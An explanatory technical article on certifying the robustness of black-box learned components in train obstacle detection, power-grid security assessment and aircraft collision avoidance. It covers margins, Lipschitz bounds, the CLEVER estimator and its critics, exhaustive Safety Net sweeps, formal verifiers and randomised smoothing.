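# Robustness certification of black-box AI components in transport and energy systems

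## What a black-box robustness certificate claims

Robustness certification establishes, with a stated guarantee, how far a component's input can change before its output becomes unacceptable. Engineers have long asked this question about sensors and controllers. It is harder to answer for a learned component, which acquires its behaviour from examples, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and harder still when the assessor can run the component but cannot look inside it.

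A camera-based obstacle detector on a train usually finds the rail track in the image first and then looks for obstacles within that region, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). An error in locating the track can therefore make the detector miss an obstacle that the later stage would have recognised. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, call obstacle detection the most challenging function that a driverless train takes over from its driver.

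Operators in a power grid's control room need to know whether the grid in its present state would withstand a disturbance such as the loss of a line. *Leveraging Multi-Task Learning for Multi-Label Power System Security Assessment* (2025) reports that they typically run simulations every 15 minutes to check this. A classifier trained on simulated cases can answer "safe" or "unsafe" much faster. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, built one for a small test grid with nine nodes. It took four inputs (the output of two generators, one uncertain load and one wind farm) and classified 98.3 per cent of unseen cases correctly. The errors they plotted lay along the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where an operator most needs the answer.

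### Why assessors work from outside, and how much they see

In certification, "black box" describes the assessor's access to a component. The assessor can run the component on chosen inputs, but its weights (the numbers set by training) and structure play no part in the assessment. Many writers use the term more loosely, for any model whose workings people cannot interpret. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis use it this way, although they had every weight of their own network.

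Suppliers keep commercial models proprietary, and some regulators lack the technical capacity to audit a model's internals. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives both as reasons for assessing models from outside, and adds that proofs using the weights become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That figure needs some caution, because *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar ceiling for one demanding kind of proof and aimed to make such proofs more efficient.

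*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, describes a partial precedent in aviation, which already accepts processors too complex for anyone to inspect fully. But that acceptance relies on long service in many devices, a falling rate of newly found faults and an exactly specified instruction set. An obstacle detector made for one type of train has none of these.

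Assessors have different levels of access to a component's output. With the least access, the assessor sees only the decision ("obstacle" or "clear") and can do little more than count the wrong ones. Many components also return a score for each possible answer, and these scores show the output moving towards a different decision before the decision changes. Some methods require scores. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often random perturbations of one input will cause a misclassification, using the highest score that any wrong answer receives under each perturbation.

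A simulator also models the consequences of an output. The component's decision moves a simulated train or changes a simulated grid, and the new state supplies the next input. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes this set-up for a detector that reads signals during shunting. At each step, the simulator picks an image that matches the train's position and the state of the signals, and the controller uses the detector's output to recompute how far the train may move. The loop is real but coarse, because the images came from a fixed collection and the researchers placed every detection at the same distance ahead of the train, as the detector gave no distances.

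Researchers disagree about how much black-box access is worth. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that weights and development records allow far more scrutiny than queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum, arguing that it yields concrete evidence about the actual system whatever its architecture. Both can be right. For example, development records might show that no training picture contained snow, whereas queries would expose the gap only if the assessor thought to test it.

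### The margin and its units

Write f for the component and x for an input. The assessor first states which outputs are acceptable at x. For the grid classifier this is usually the class it gave to x itself. For the obstacle detector the rule may be lopsided, because losing a real obstacle is dangerous and a false alarm is merely costly. The margin at x is then

r(x) = the largest r such that f(x′) is acceptable for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

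where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Put the other way round, it is the distance from x to the nearest input at which the component fails. A certified margin is a value that, on stated assumptions, does not exceed r(x). If the true margin is 0.05, a certificate for 0.02 is cautious and a certificate for 0.06 is false. Often the assessor fixes the size in advance instead. The perturbation domain is the stated set of changes under which the output must stay acceptable, and ε is its size; the certificate then has to show that r(x) is at least ε.

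When "acceptable" means "unchanged", the margin does not measure whether the original output was correct. If the detector misses an obstacle at x, a wide margin guarantees that it will also miss the obstacle under any perturbation within that margin.

Distance needs a definition too, and the number means nothing without it. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis scale each input to run from 0 to 1 over its range, which is 0 to 200 MW for the load and 0 to 300 MW for the wind farm. Suppose the load rises by 6 MW (0.03 on that scale), the wind farm drops by 12 MW (0.04), and the two generators hold steady. Four common measures give this one disturbance four sizes:

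| Measure | What it computes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.04 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.05 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.07 |
| L0 | number of inputs that changed | 2 |

A certified margin of 0.045 covers the disturbance under L∞ but not under L2. L∞ has the plainest meaning for grid operators because it lets every input move by up to r at the same time. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis illustrate the kind of guarantee this gives with a network that will classify as safe every state with one generator between 50 and 100 MW and another between 30 and 80 MW.

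A suitable distance is harder to choose for images. In a grey image of two million pixels, darkening every pixel by one per cent of the brightness range has an L2 size of about 14, while flipping a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1, yet few people would notice either change. Delseny and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the analyst and list finding a good measure of image similarity as an unsolved problem. Any margin quoted for a camera therefore depends on a distance that may not match how similar two images look.

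Some components return a number instead of a class, such as a grid's damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations die away. A prediction is then acceptable if it stays within a tolerance τ of the original, and the margin is the largest r such that |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every x′ within distance r of x. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis sketch a stricter version that compares each prediction with the true value at x′. This tests whether predictions are correct as well as steady, but somebody has to calculate the true values independently.

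The grid also shows that a bigger margin is not always better. A perturbation may push the grid itself across the security boundary, and the label should then change. If a classifier's margin extends across the true boundary, the classifier must be wrong for some inputs within that margin. Because a changed label may be correct, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis propose checking each suspicious input with conventional calculations before counting it as an error.

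An assessor who has the component's weights can compute r(x) exactly, with no sampling error. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis rewrote their network, which had three layers of 50 neurons, as an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable per neuron, and used a solver to find the smallest perturbation that changes the class. This took 5.5 seconds per input on average, or 0.3 seconds after they forced 80 per cent of the weights to zero, which lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. An assessor who can only query the component may miss a failure at an input between those tried, so a worst-case guarantee requires either an assumption about how sharply the output can change or a perturbation domain small enough to test in full. White-box proofs take more computation as the number of neurons grows, and they cover only the network, not the camera or meter that feeds it.

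### Four claims with the same ε

Two certificates can quote the same ε and promise very different things.

The strongest claim about a single input is the worst-case claim that no perturbation of that input within ε produces an unacceptable output, so one counterexample refutes it.

A probabilistic claim about a single input is weaker: if perturbations of this input arise at random in the stated way, the output is unacceptable with probability at most p_max, the highest failure probability that the authority or the safety analysis accepts. RoMA supports claims of this kind. Because the evidence is a sample, the certificate also carries a confidence level 1 − α, where α is the chance that the sampling procedure issues a false certificate. A single failure does not refute the certificate. With p_max at 1 in 1,000, ten failures in 10,000 fresh samples match the maximum rate the certificate allows,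 while thirty would defeat it. Twelve would neither confirm nor defeat it, although Levy and Perl write that a re-test always does one or the other.

The average claim is that the probability of an unacceptable output, averaged over the operational design domain and weighted by how often each condition occurs, is at most p_max. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the component is specified to work. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway uses, gives the example of a system that inspects welds in photographs, for which experts allowed rotations between −30° and +30° and shifts of the piece by up to 5 millimetres. The operational profile is how often each condition occurs in service. Levy and Perl include this profile in their certificate as "exposure weights", multiplying the failure probability in each condition by that condition's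 frequency and adding the results.

The weights can decide the outcome. An obstacle detector might fail once in 100 encounters in fog and once in 100,000 in clear air. On a line with fog 2 per cent of the time, its average failure rate is about 0.0002, well below a p_max of 0.001. With fog 10 per cent of the time, the same detector narrowly fails. Too many failures in a representative sample refute an average claim. Weather records also refute it if they show that the profile was wrong and the corrected average exceeds p_max. A single failing input cannot refute it, nor can a high failure rate in one condition if that condition is rare enough.

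The sample may also leave out some inputs. The tool in *gRoMA* (2023) extends RoMA from one input to a whole category of outputs, but according to Levy and Perl, it runs the local test only on inputs that the network already classifies correctly. The resulting average measures how often perturbation makes a correct classification wrong, and doesn't include the errors that the network makes without perturbation.

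The final, closed-loop claim is that the train or grid acting on the component's outputs stays within safe limits for the whole run as long as disturbances stay within the stated bounds. A single run that breaks the limits refutes this claim if it covers every run. If the claim allows a small probability of breaking them, refuting it takes more such runs than that probability can plausibly explain. Evidence that the simulator misrepresents the real train or grid removes the support for the claim but does not prove it false.

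A small error rate per decision can become a much larger one over a longer period. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) tested detectors that decide, from short windows of measurements, whether to disconnect a faulty line. After a fault had cleared, the rate of false trips per window was small, but the rate of unwanted signals per episode was roughly a hundred times higher. The data were simulated, but the mechanism is general, because a long episode contains many windows and each can produce an error. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per window would give about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one error over a hundred windows. Feedback, in which one wrong output alters the next input, could increase this further.

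### Which disturbances, and whose word

Delseny and colleagues give "robustness" two meanings. Locally, it is the extent to which a system provides equivalent responses for similar inputs; globally, it is the system's ability to perform its intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers both ideas in its guidance but names them separately. Stability means that the output holds under expected fluctuations such as sensor noise, while robustness means that behaviour stays acceptable in adverse conditions. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues note in *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, that the agency extends robustness to edge cases, outliers, inputs from outside the expected distribution and even adversarial inputs. A certified margin of small radius is thus mostly evidence of stability, since an image of track buried in snow is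 far from the clear image by all four measures above.

"Global" is just as ambiguous. Wang and colleagues use it for a guarantee over the entire input domain, while *gRoMA* uses it for a probability that applies to a whole category.

Certificates also differ in whether they cover random disturbances or deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for a perturbation that works, however improbable, so a low failure probability under random noise offers little protection. Only the worst-case claim covers an attacker, and only if the attacker stays within ε. Assessors may have grounds for leaving attacks out. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, did so for the track detector of a driverless regional train, after a risk analysis had rated the likelihood of a tailored attack as negligible. They instead drew the test disturbances from the ODD: sensor noise, bad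 lighting, dust and droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric shifts. They concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete and ask for a separate search for unknown weaknesses. They also warn that a fixed threshold on a component's score can create false confidence about the system, because a component's error is not the same event as a danger to passengers.

A mathematical robustness certificate covers inputs that nobody has tested, provided its stated assumptions hold. Testing shows only how the component behaved on the inputs tried, so failing to find an adversarial example does not prove local robustness, as Delseny and colleagues point out. Regulators use "certification" in another sense. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a third party's written assurance that a product,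 process or service meets specified requirements. The paper found no method that provided this assurance for machine-learning software at the time. A proven robustness margin can be evidence for such an assurance if the requirements specify the claim, the distance measure and the value of ε.

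## Margins from testing: smoothness assumptions and exhaustive checks

An assessor who can only query a component cannot prove a worst-case margin from its outputs alone, however many queries they make. Suppose the assessor tests a component f at x and at many other inputs within distance r of x, and every output is acceptable, but some input z within that distance remains untested. A second component g could match f everywhere except within d/2 of z, where d is the distance from z to the nearest tested input, and give unacceptable outputs there. Since f and g give the same output at every tested input, any rule that certifies a margin of r for f from those outputs must also certify it for g, even though g fails at z.

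Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because g returns the same answers as f and the assessor therefore chooses the same queries. Seeing scores does not help either, since g can have the same scores as f at every tested input. Random queries have some chance of landing in g's bad region, but the region can be small enough to make that chance negligible. Random sampling can therefore support a claim that failures are rare, but it cannot rule them out.

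*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) formalizes certification by query and relates it to an attacker who also has a limited number of queries. Limiting the attacker's queries is a sensible way to weaken the worst-case claim, but it has no obvious counterpart for accidental disturbances such as rain and sensor noise, which do not result from querying the system for failures.

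To keep the full worst-case claim, the assessor has to rule out g by limiting either how fast the output can change or how many inputs there are.

### What a limit on steepness buys

A function h is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

L is a speed limit on the output. To get a margin from it, let h be the score of the class that the component chose at x minus the score of a rival class. The decision can switch to the rival only if this gap falls to zero. The speed limit gives h(x′) ≥ h(x) − L · ‖x′ − x‖, and the right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖x′ − x‖ is less than h(x)/L. Hence

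certified margin = score gap / L.

With a gap of 3 and L = 20, the margin is 0.15. At a distance of 0.1, the gap is still at least 1. For the grid classifier of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, a margin of 0.15 under L∞ would allow the load to change by 30 MW and the wind farm's output by 45 MW at the same time. If there are several rival classes, the assessor calculates gap/L for each and takes the smallest. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove the result in this form in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They also cover the case where L holds only within some radius R of x, for which the margin is the smaller of gap/L and R.

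L depends on how the assessor measures distance. Suppose that, at its steepest, the gap changes by 5 for each unit of change in each of four inputs. Under L∞, all four inputs can move by the full distance at once, so L is 20 and a gap of 3 gives a margin of 0.15. Under L2, L is only 10, and the margin for the same classifier is 0.3. A supplier who quotes L must also state whether it limits the gap or each score separately. If it limits each score, the gap can close at twice that rate, and the margin halves.

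For a component that returns a number, with a tolerance of τ, the same reasoning gives a margin of τ/L.

One query is now enough to certify a region, and many queries can certify a larger one. If the gap were 3 at every tested input, each query would certify a cube 0.3 wide, and 4⁴ = 256 queries would cover the whole input range of a classifier with four inputs. With twenty inputs, the assessor would need 4²⁰, or about a trillion queries. In practice, no number of queries covers the whole range, because the gap and the margin both shrink to zero at the boundary between two classes.

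### Where the value of L comes from

The supplier can build the network so that L stays below a chosen value. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* recommends such networks for railways and names DEEL-Lip, a software library for building them. It also suggests that when the certified margin for an input is too small, the system in service could trigger a fallback, a slower formal check or human intervention. For the bound on L, the assessor relies on evidence about how the supplier built the network. Queries can refute the bound by finding two inputs with a steeper slope between them, but they cannot confirm it.

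Anyone with the weights can calculate an upper bound on L, most simply by multiplying together the largest amplification each layer can produce. If ten layers each amplify by at most 3, the product is 59,049, and a gap of 3 yields a margin of about 0.00005. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) calls such bounds typically vacuous. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that even approximating L well is computationally hard in general. According to the 2022 paper, the 2020 paper's exact method handled networks of up to tens of neurons.

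An assessor with neither the weights nor a supplier's guarantee might try to estimate L by sampling pairs of inputs and recording the steepest slope between them. This estimate can never exceed L, which is the limit over all pairs, and will usually be lower. Since L is in the denominator of the margin, an estimate that is too low gives a margin that is too high. If the true L is 20 and the steepest slope found is 12, the assessor reports a margin of 0.25 for a decision that could change at 0.15. A certificate needs an upper bound on L, and *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the general point that data can give only a lower confidence bound while some inputs remain unsampled.

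Extra assumptions about the function can limit how far a sampled estimate falls short of the Lipschitz constant L, but a small tolerance can require many samples. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that an estimate from n random samples misses L by more than a tolerance δ. The bound is 3·exp(−nκδ^(2m−1)), where m is the number of inputs and κ is a constant that depends on m. With five inputs, the exponent on δ is 9, so halving the tolerance requires 512 times as many samples for the same bound.

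### CLEVER and its critics

The best-known attempt to estimate L from samples is CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in the 2018 paper that proves the margin formula. It uses extreme-value statistics, which deals with the largest values in a sample. Under general conditions, the maxima of many large batches follow one of three families of distribution. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end, so fitting it to the batch maxima gives an estimate of the highest possible value, even if no sample reached it.

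CLEVER draws 1,024 random points around an image, calculates how steeply the score gap changes at each, and keeps the largest value. It repeats this 500 times, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as its estimate of L. The CLEVER score is the score gap divided by this estimate. The fit looked good by a standard statistical test for nearly all images. But a good fit to the observed maxima may give little information about a rare steep region that no batch sampled.

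Weng and colleagues checked their scores against attacks. A successful attack at some distance shows that the true margin is smaller than that distance, so any higher score is wrong as a certificate. Most scores passed this check, but on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the L2 score exceeded the distance of a successful attack for 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on the attack's target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. However, attacks do not always find the nearest failure, so other scores may also have been too high but gone undetected.

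CLEVER also needs the weights, because it calculates slopes by working backwards through the network. An assessor limited to queries would have to estimate each slope by nudging every input in turn. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, this would take about 1.6 billion queries per image and rival class. Wood and Zhang's 1996 method needs only the slopes between pairs of sampled points, and Weng and colleagues tested it for comparison. On one small image classifier, it gave an average margin of 0.148 under L∞, although an attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.023. The method badly underestimated L because the line between two random points in 3,072 dimensions almost never follows the direction in which the score changes fastest.

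In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses a staircase function to round each input to one of 255 levels before it reaches an ordinary, fragile network. The network behaves almost as before, but its output is now flat nearly everywhere and jumps at the edges of the steps. CLEVER samples the flat parts and gives the network an excellent score. A staircase function has no finite L, which puts it outside CLEVER's stated scope, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which have a finite L. If the ramps took up one ten-millionth of the range of a single input, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples missed them. The user would get no warning, because a failed estimate can produce the same high score as a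 robust network.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they had designed the method for developers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore skip over the staircase when calculating slopes. When the researchers did this for a 121-layer network with two kinds of input rounding, its scores did not rise. This answers the objection for developers, but the researchers concede it for assessors who cannot see whether a component contains a staircase, and they state that CLEVER is not meant for black-box use.

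Later work mostly agrees with Goodfellow about what the score means. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a soundness problem, and *LipBaB* (2021), which computes L exactly for some networks, lists CLEVER as a heuristic. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with a method that gives guaranteed bounds. CLEVER's estimates of L were about 1 per cent too low on average, a small error but in the unsafe direction. In one case it estimated L at about 127 at one stage of training and less than 4 at every other stage, and only the guaranteed method could show that the higher figure was an error. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still lists CLEVER as an estimation method, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) recommends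 the Wood and Zhang method for black-box functions. Both methods can help an assessor decide where to look for problems, but neither can support a worst-case certificate.

### Safety Nets: testing every input

The impossibility argument applies only if some input is untested. If a component can receive only a finite list of inputs, the assessor can test them all without assuming anything about steepness. Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed this in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* for the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. They put a rounding step in front of the network so that it receives only points on a fixed grid.

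For the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, designers calculate offline a table that scores each possible instruction to the pilot in each situation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw tables at hundreds of gigabytes and a reduced version at 4 GiB or more, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Neural networks can store an approximation of the table in far less space, but the approximation is sometimes wrong, and a wrong instruction could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

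A Safety Net keeps the network and adds a list of its mistakes. Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They proceeded as follows:

1. They divided each input into fixed values. An HCAS network takes 32 values for the distance to the other aircraft, 41 for its bearing and 41 for its relative heading, which makes 53,792 combinations.
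2. They trained the networks on the complete reference table. They held no data back for testing, because the aim was to memorise the table and not to generalise from it.
3. They ran each network on every combination and compared its instruction with the table's.
4. They stored every combination on which the two disagreed, together with the correct instruction.

In service, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest stored combination and looks it up in the list of mistakes. If it finds an entry, it issues the stored instruction. Otherwise it runs the network, whose answer the sweep has already shown to be correct for that combination.

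| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Combinations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Combinations in all | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks agree with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mistakes stored (approx.) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per instruction (CPU) | 20 µs | 46 µs |

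The counts of mistakes in the table are calculated from the error percentages that Christensen and colleagues give. The system updates once a second, so the time per instruction is not an obstacle. At 46 microseconds each, sweeping all 36.5 million VCAS combinations would take less than half an hour on the researchers' workstation, compared with 269 hours for training.

The memory comparison is less convincing. The paper compares its totals of 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS with the 4 GiB of a full table, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than ACAS X (HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second). A plain array with one byte for each combination of inputs would hold every correct instruction in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, without a network. The paper estimates that storing the mistakes more compactly would reduce the VCAS total to 20 MiB, which is less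 than the array needs. A network might save more memory on the full systems, for which Christensen and colleagues estimate up to 1.2 billion combinations per network, but nobody has yet built a Safety Net of that size.

The sweep provides very strong assurance and needs only queries. It counts errors exactly, whereas sampling would estimate them, and Christensen and colleagues use it to argue that a Safety Net meets several of EASA's objectives for learned components. The sweep checks only that the system agrees with the reference table, so it cannot detect flaws in the table. It also requires a reference. Collision avoidance has one because the network replaced a table, but no table lists the correct answer for every image that an obstacle detector might receive.

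### Between the grid points

The guarantee covers only the grid points, but an aircraft can also be between them. In that case the Safety Net rounds to the nearest grid point and uses its answer, which nobody has shown to be the best one for the true position. The original systems instead blend the scores of neighbouring grid points, so their answers can differ from the Safety Net's. Jia and Rinard report that rounding to the nearest point has given acceptable accuracy for ACAS in simulation, which is useful evidence but much weaker than the exact agreement at the grid points.

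The effect of rounding depends on the spacing. HCAS uses steps of 25 feet when the other aircraft is very close and 8,000 feet at the longest ranges. Its bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 48,000 feet, this can shift the other aircraft's rounded position sideways by up to about 3,800 feet.

The sweep lets an assessor calculate exact margins. Since the output is constant within the cell around each grid point, the margin at any position is the distance to the nearest cell with a different instruction. That margin is tiny when an aircraft is almost halfway between two grid points with different instructions, so slight sensor noise can change the output even though each instruction is correct at its own grid point. A complete sweep therefore does not establish stability in EASA's sense.

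For a component that does not round its inputs, a Lipschitz bound could cover the positions between grid points. On a grid with 100 values per input, scaled from 0 to 1, every position is within about 0.005 of a grid point under L∞. With L = 20, the decision cannot change within that distance if the score gap at the grid point exceeds 0.1. Formal proof is another option. An earlier version of Safety Nets, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, split the range of situations into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove agreement at every position in each box. This required the weights, and the researchers applied it only to one pair of speeds and a time to closest approach of zero.

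### How fast the cost grows

Each extra input multiplies the number of cases by the number of values tested for it. Five inputs at 100 values each give 10¹⁰ cases, which would take about six days on one processor at 50 microseconds per case. A sixth input raises that to about a year and a half. Many processors can share the work, so the practical limit might be six or seven inputs at this resolution, or a few more with coarser steps.

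Camera images have too many possible values to test exhaustively. Even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Restricting the test to small changes hardly helps. If each pixel may go up one level, down one level or stay the same, a single image still has about 10³⁷⁴ variants.

An assessor can, however, enumerate disturbances that take only a few numbers to describe. The weld-inspection system has limits of 30° of rotation and 5 millimetres of shift either way. Rotating one photograph in steps of 0.1° and shifting it in steps of 0.1 millimetres along two axes gives about six million variants, and a computer can test them all. The result holds only for that photograph and those steps, and does not cover other disturbances such as rain on the lens.

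### What verification with the weights can reach

Formal verification of the ACAS Xu networks is the natural benchmark for both approaches because it covers every point in a continuous region without assuming a value of L. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for this purpose. It handles networks made of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed pattern of which units pass their input on, the network is a set of linear equations, but even 100 units allow about 10³⁰ such patterns.

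Reluplex avoids going through most of these. It searches the region for an input that breaks the required property, at first allowing the inputs and outputs of the ReLU units to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies, splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to another type of network, notes that many problems need no such splitting. The solver returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

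*Reluplex* reports handling networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could, but those networks were still small. In their reply to Goodfellow, Weng and colleagues say that verifying a network with a few hundred neurons takes a few hours for a single input. Christensen and colleagues add that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size, and that researchers have used such tools to prove selected properties of collision-avoidance networks but never full agreement with the table.

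Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest in which eight teams ran their tools on 25 sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021 and that most of the problems it can solve take it no more than five minutes. Le and Cao used it on networks that classify 28-by-28-pixel images, which have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. They still chose a small four-layer design to keep verification tractable, and a camera on a train produces images thousands of times larger.

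Computer proofs can also be wrong. Le and Cao cite a set of test problems, designed to expose rounding errors in the verifiers' arithmetic, on which 3 per cent of verdicts were incorrect. A sweep avoids this problem if the assessor runs the component on the hardware it will use in service, because the sweep records the component's actual outputs.

In their main experiment, Le and Cao trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. All ten reached about 99.5 per cent accuracy. With ε set at 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified 54 per cent of the test images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 29 percentage points. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference. A supplier who retrains a component, even on the same data, therefore needs a new certificate for it.

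## Randomised smoothing: certifying the component under added noise

Randomised smoothing uses random queries to certify a new component built from the original component f, because such queries cannot certify f itself. The new component adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Few copies land in a small region where f fails, so that region has little effect on which answer is most common. The method needs only queries to f, works for networks of any size and requires no assumption about how steeply f can change.

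### The smoothed classifier and its margin

Gaussian noise follows the bell curve, and its spread σ is the standard deviation of the change to each input value. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class that f(x + noise) returns most often,

where the noise is Gaussian with spread σ, drawn independently for each value. Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the winning class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p exceeds one half, g returns the same class at every input within an L2 distance of

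R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified margin is σΦ⁻¹(p) ≈ 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The proof uses the least robust f that fits what the assessor knows, which is only that f gives the winning class to a share p of the cloud of noisy copies around x. Moving the input by δ moves the cloud by δ. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust f as one that gives the winning class to points that are likely in the original cloud but unlikely in the moved one. For two Gaussian clouds, these points fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for a share p of the original cloud to fall on the winning side. As the cloud moves towards the boundary, the winning share falls to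 Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a move of 0.2 lowers it from 0.9 to about 0.68. The share reaches one half when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at a distance of R. Every other f with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so R is safe for all of them. R is also the largest radius that can be certified from p, since f might have that flat boundary.

R is also a Lipschitz margin. Later proofs, which Cohen and colleagues cite, show that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by this limit gives R. The limit depends only on the added noise, so nobody has to estimate it.

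A longer formula also uses the runner-up's probability: R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this formula can certify an input even if no class has a majority. If p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, the radius is 0.36σ, whereas the short formula gives no certified radius.

### Drawing the samples

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the assessor has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

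1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run f on them and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how many f assigns to the candidate.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, issue the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the most frequent class in one batch tends to look more common there than it really is.

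If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), because for any smaller p the probability of complete agreement would be below α. With α = 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Radius | Radius if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
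| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Even if f gave the same answer everywhere, 100,000 samples could not certify a radius above 3.81σ. (Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ, which would take about 220,000 samples.) If f assigns just 1,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies to other classes, the lower bound on the top class's probability drops to about 0.989 and the radius to 2.29σ.

Tightening α to one in a million lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only slightly, to 3.64σ for 100,000 samples. The stricter value is useful because α applies to each certificate separately, so a thousand certificates at α = 0.001 could include one false certificate on average.

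### How little of an image the radius covers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is 0.95. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by 0.95/√150,528 ≈ 0.0025, or about 0.6 of one grey level on a scale of 0 to 255. The change can be larger if it is confined to fewer pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 25 levels in 100 pixels, or of the full 255 in a single pixel.

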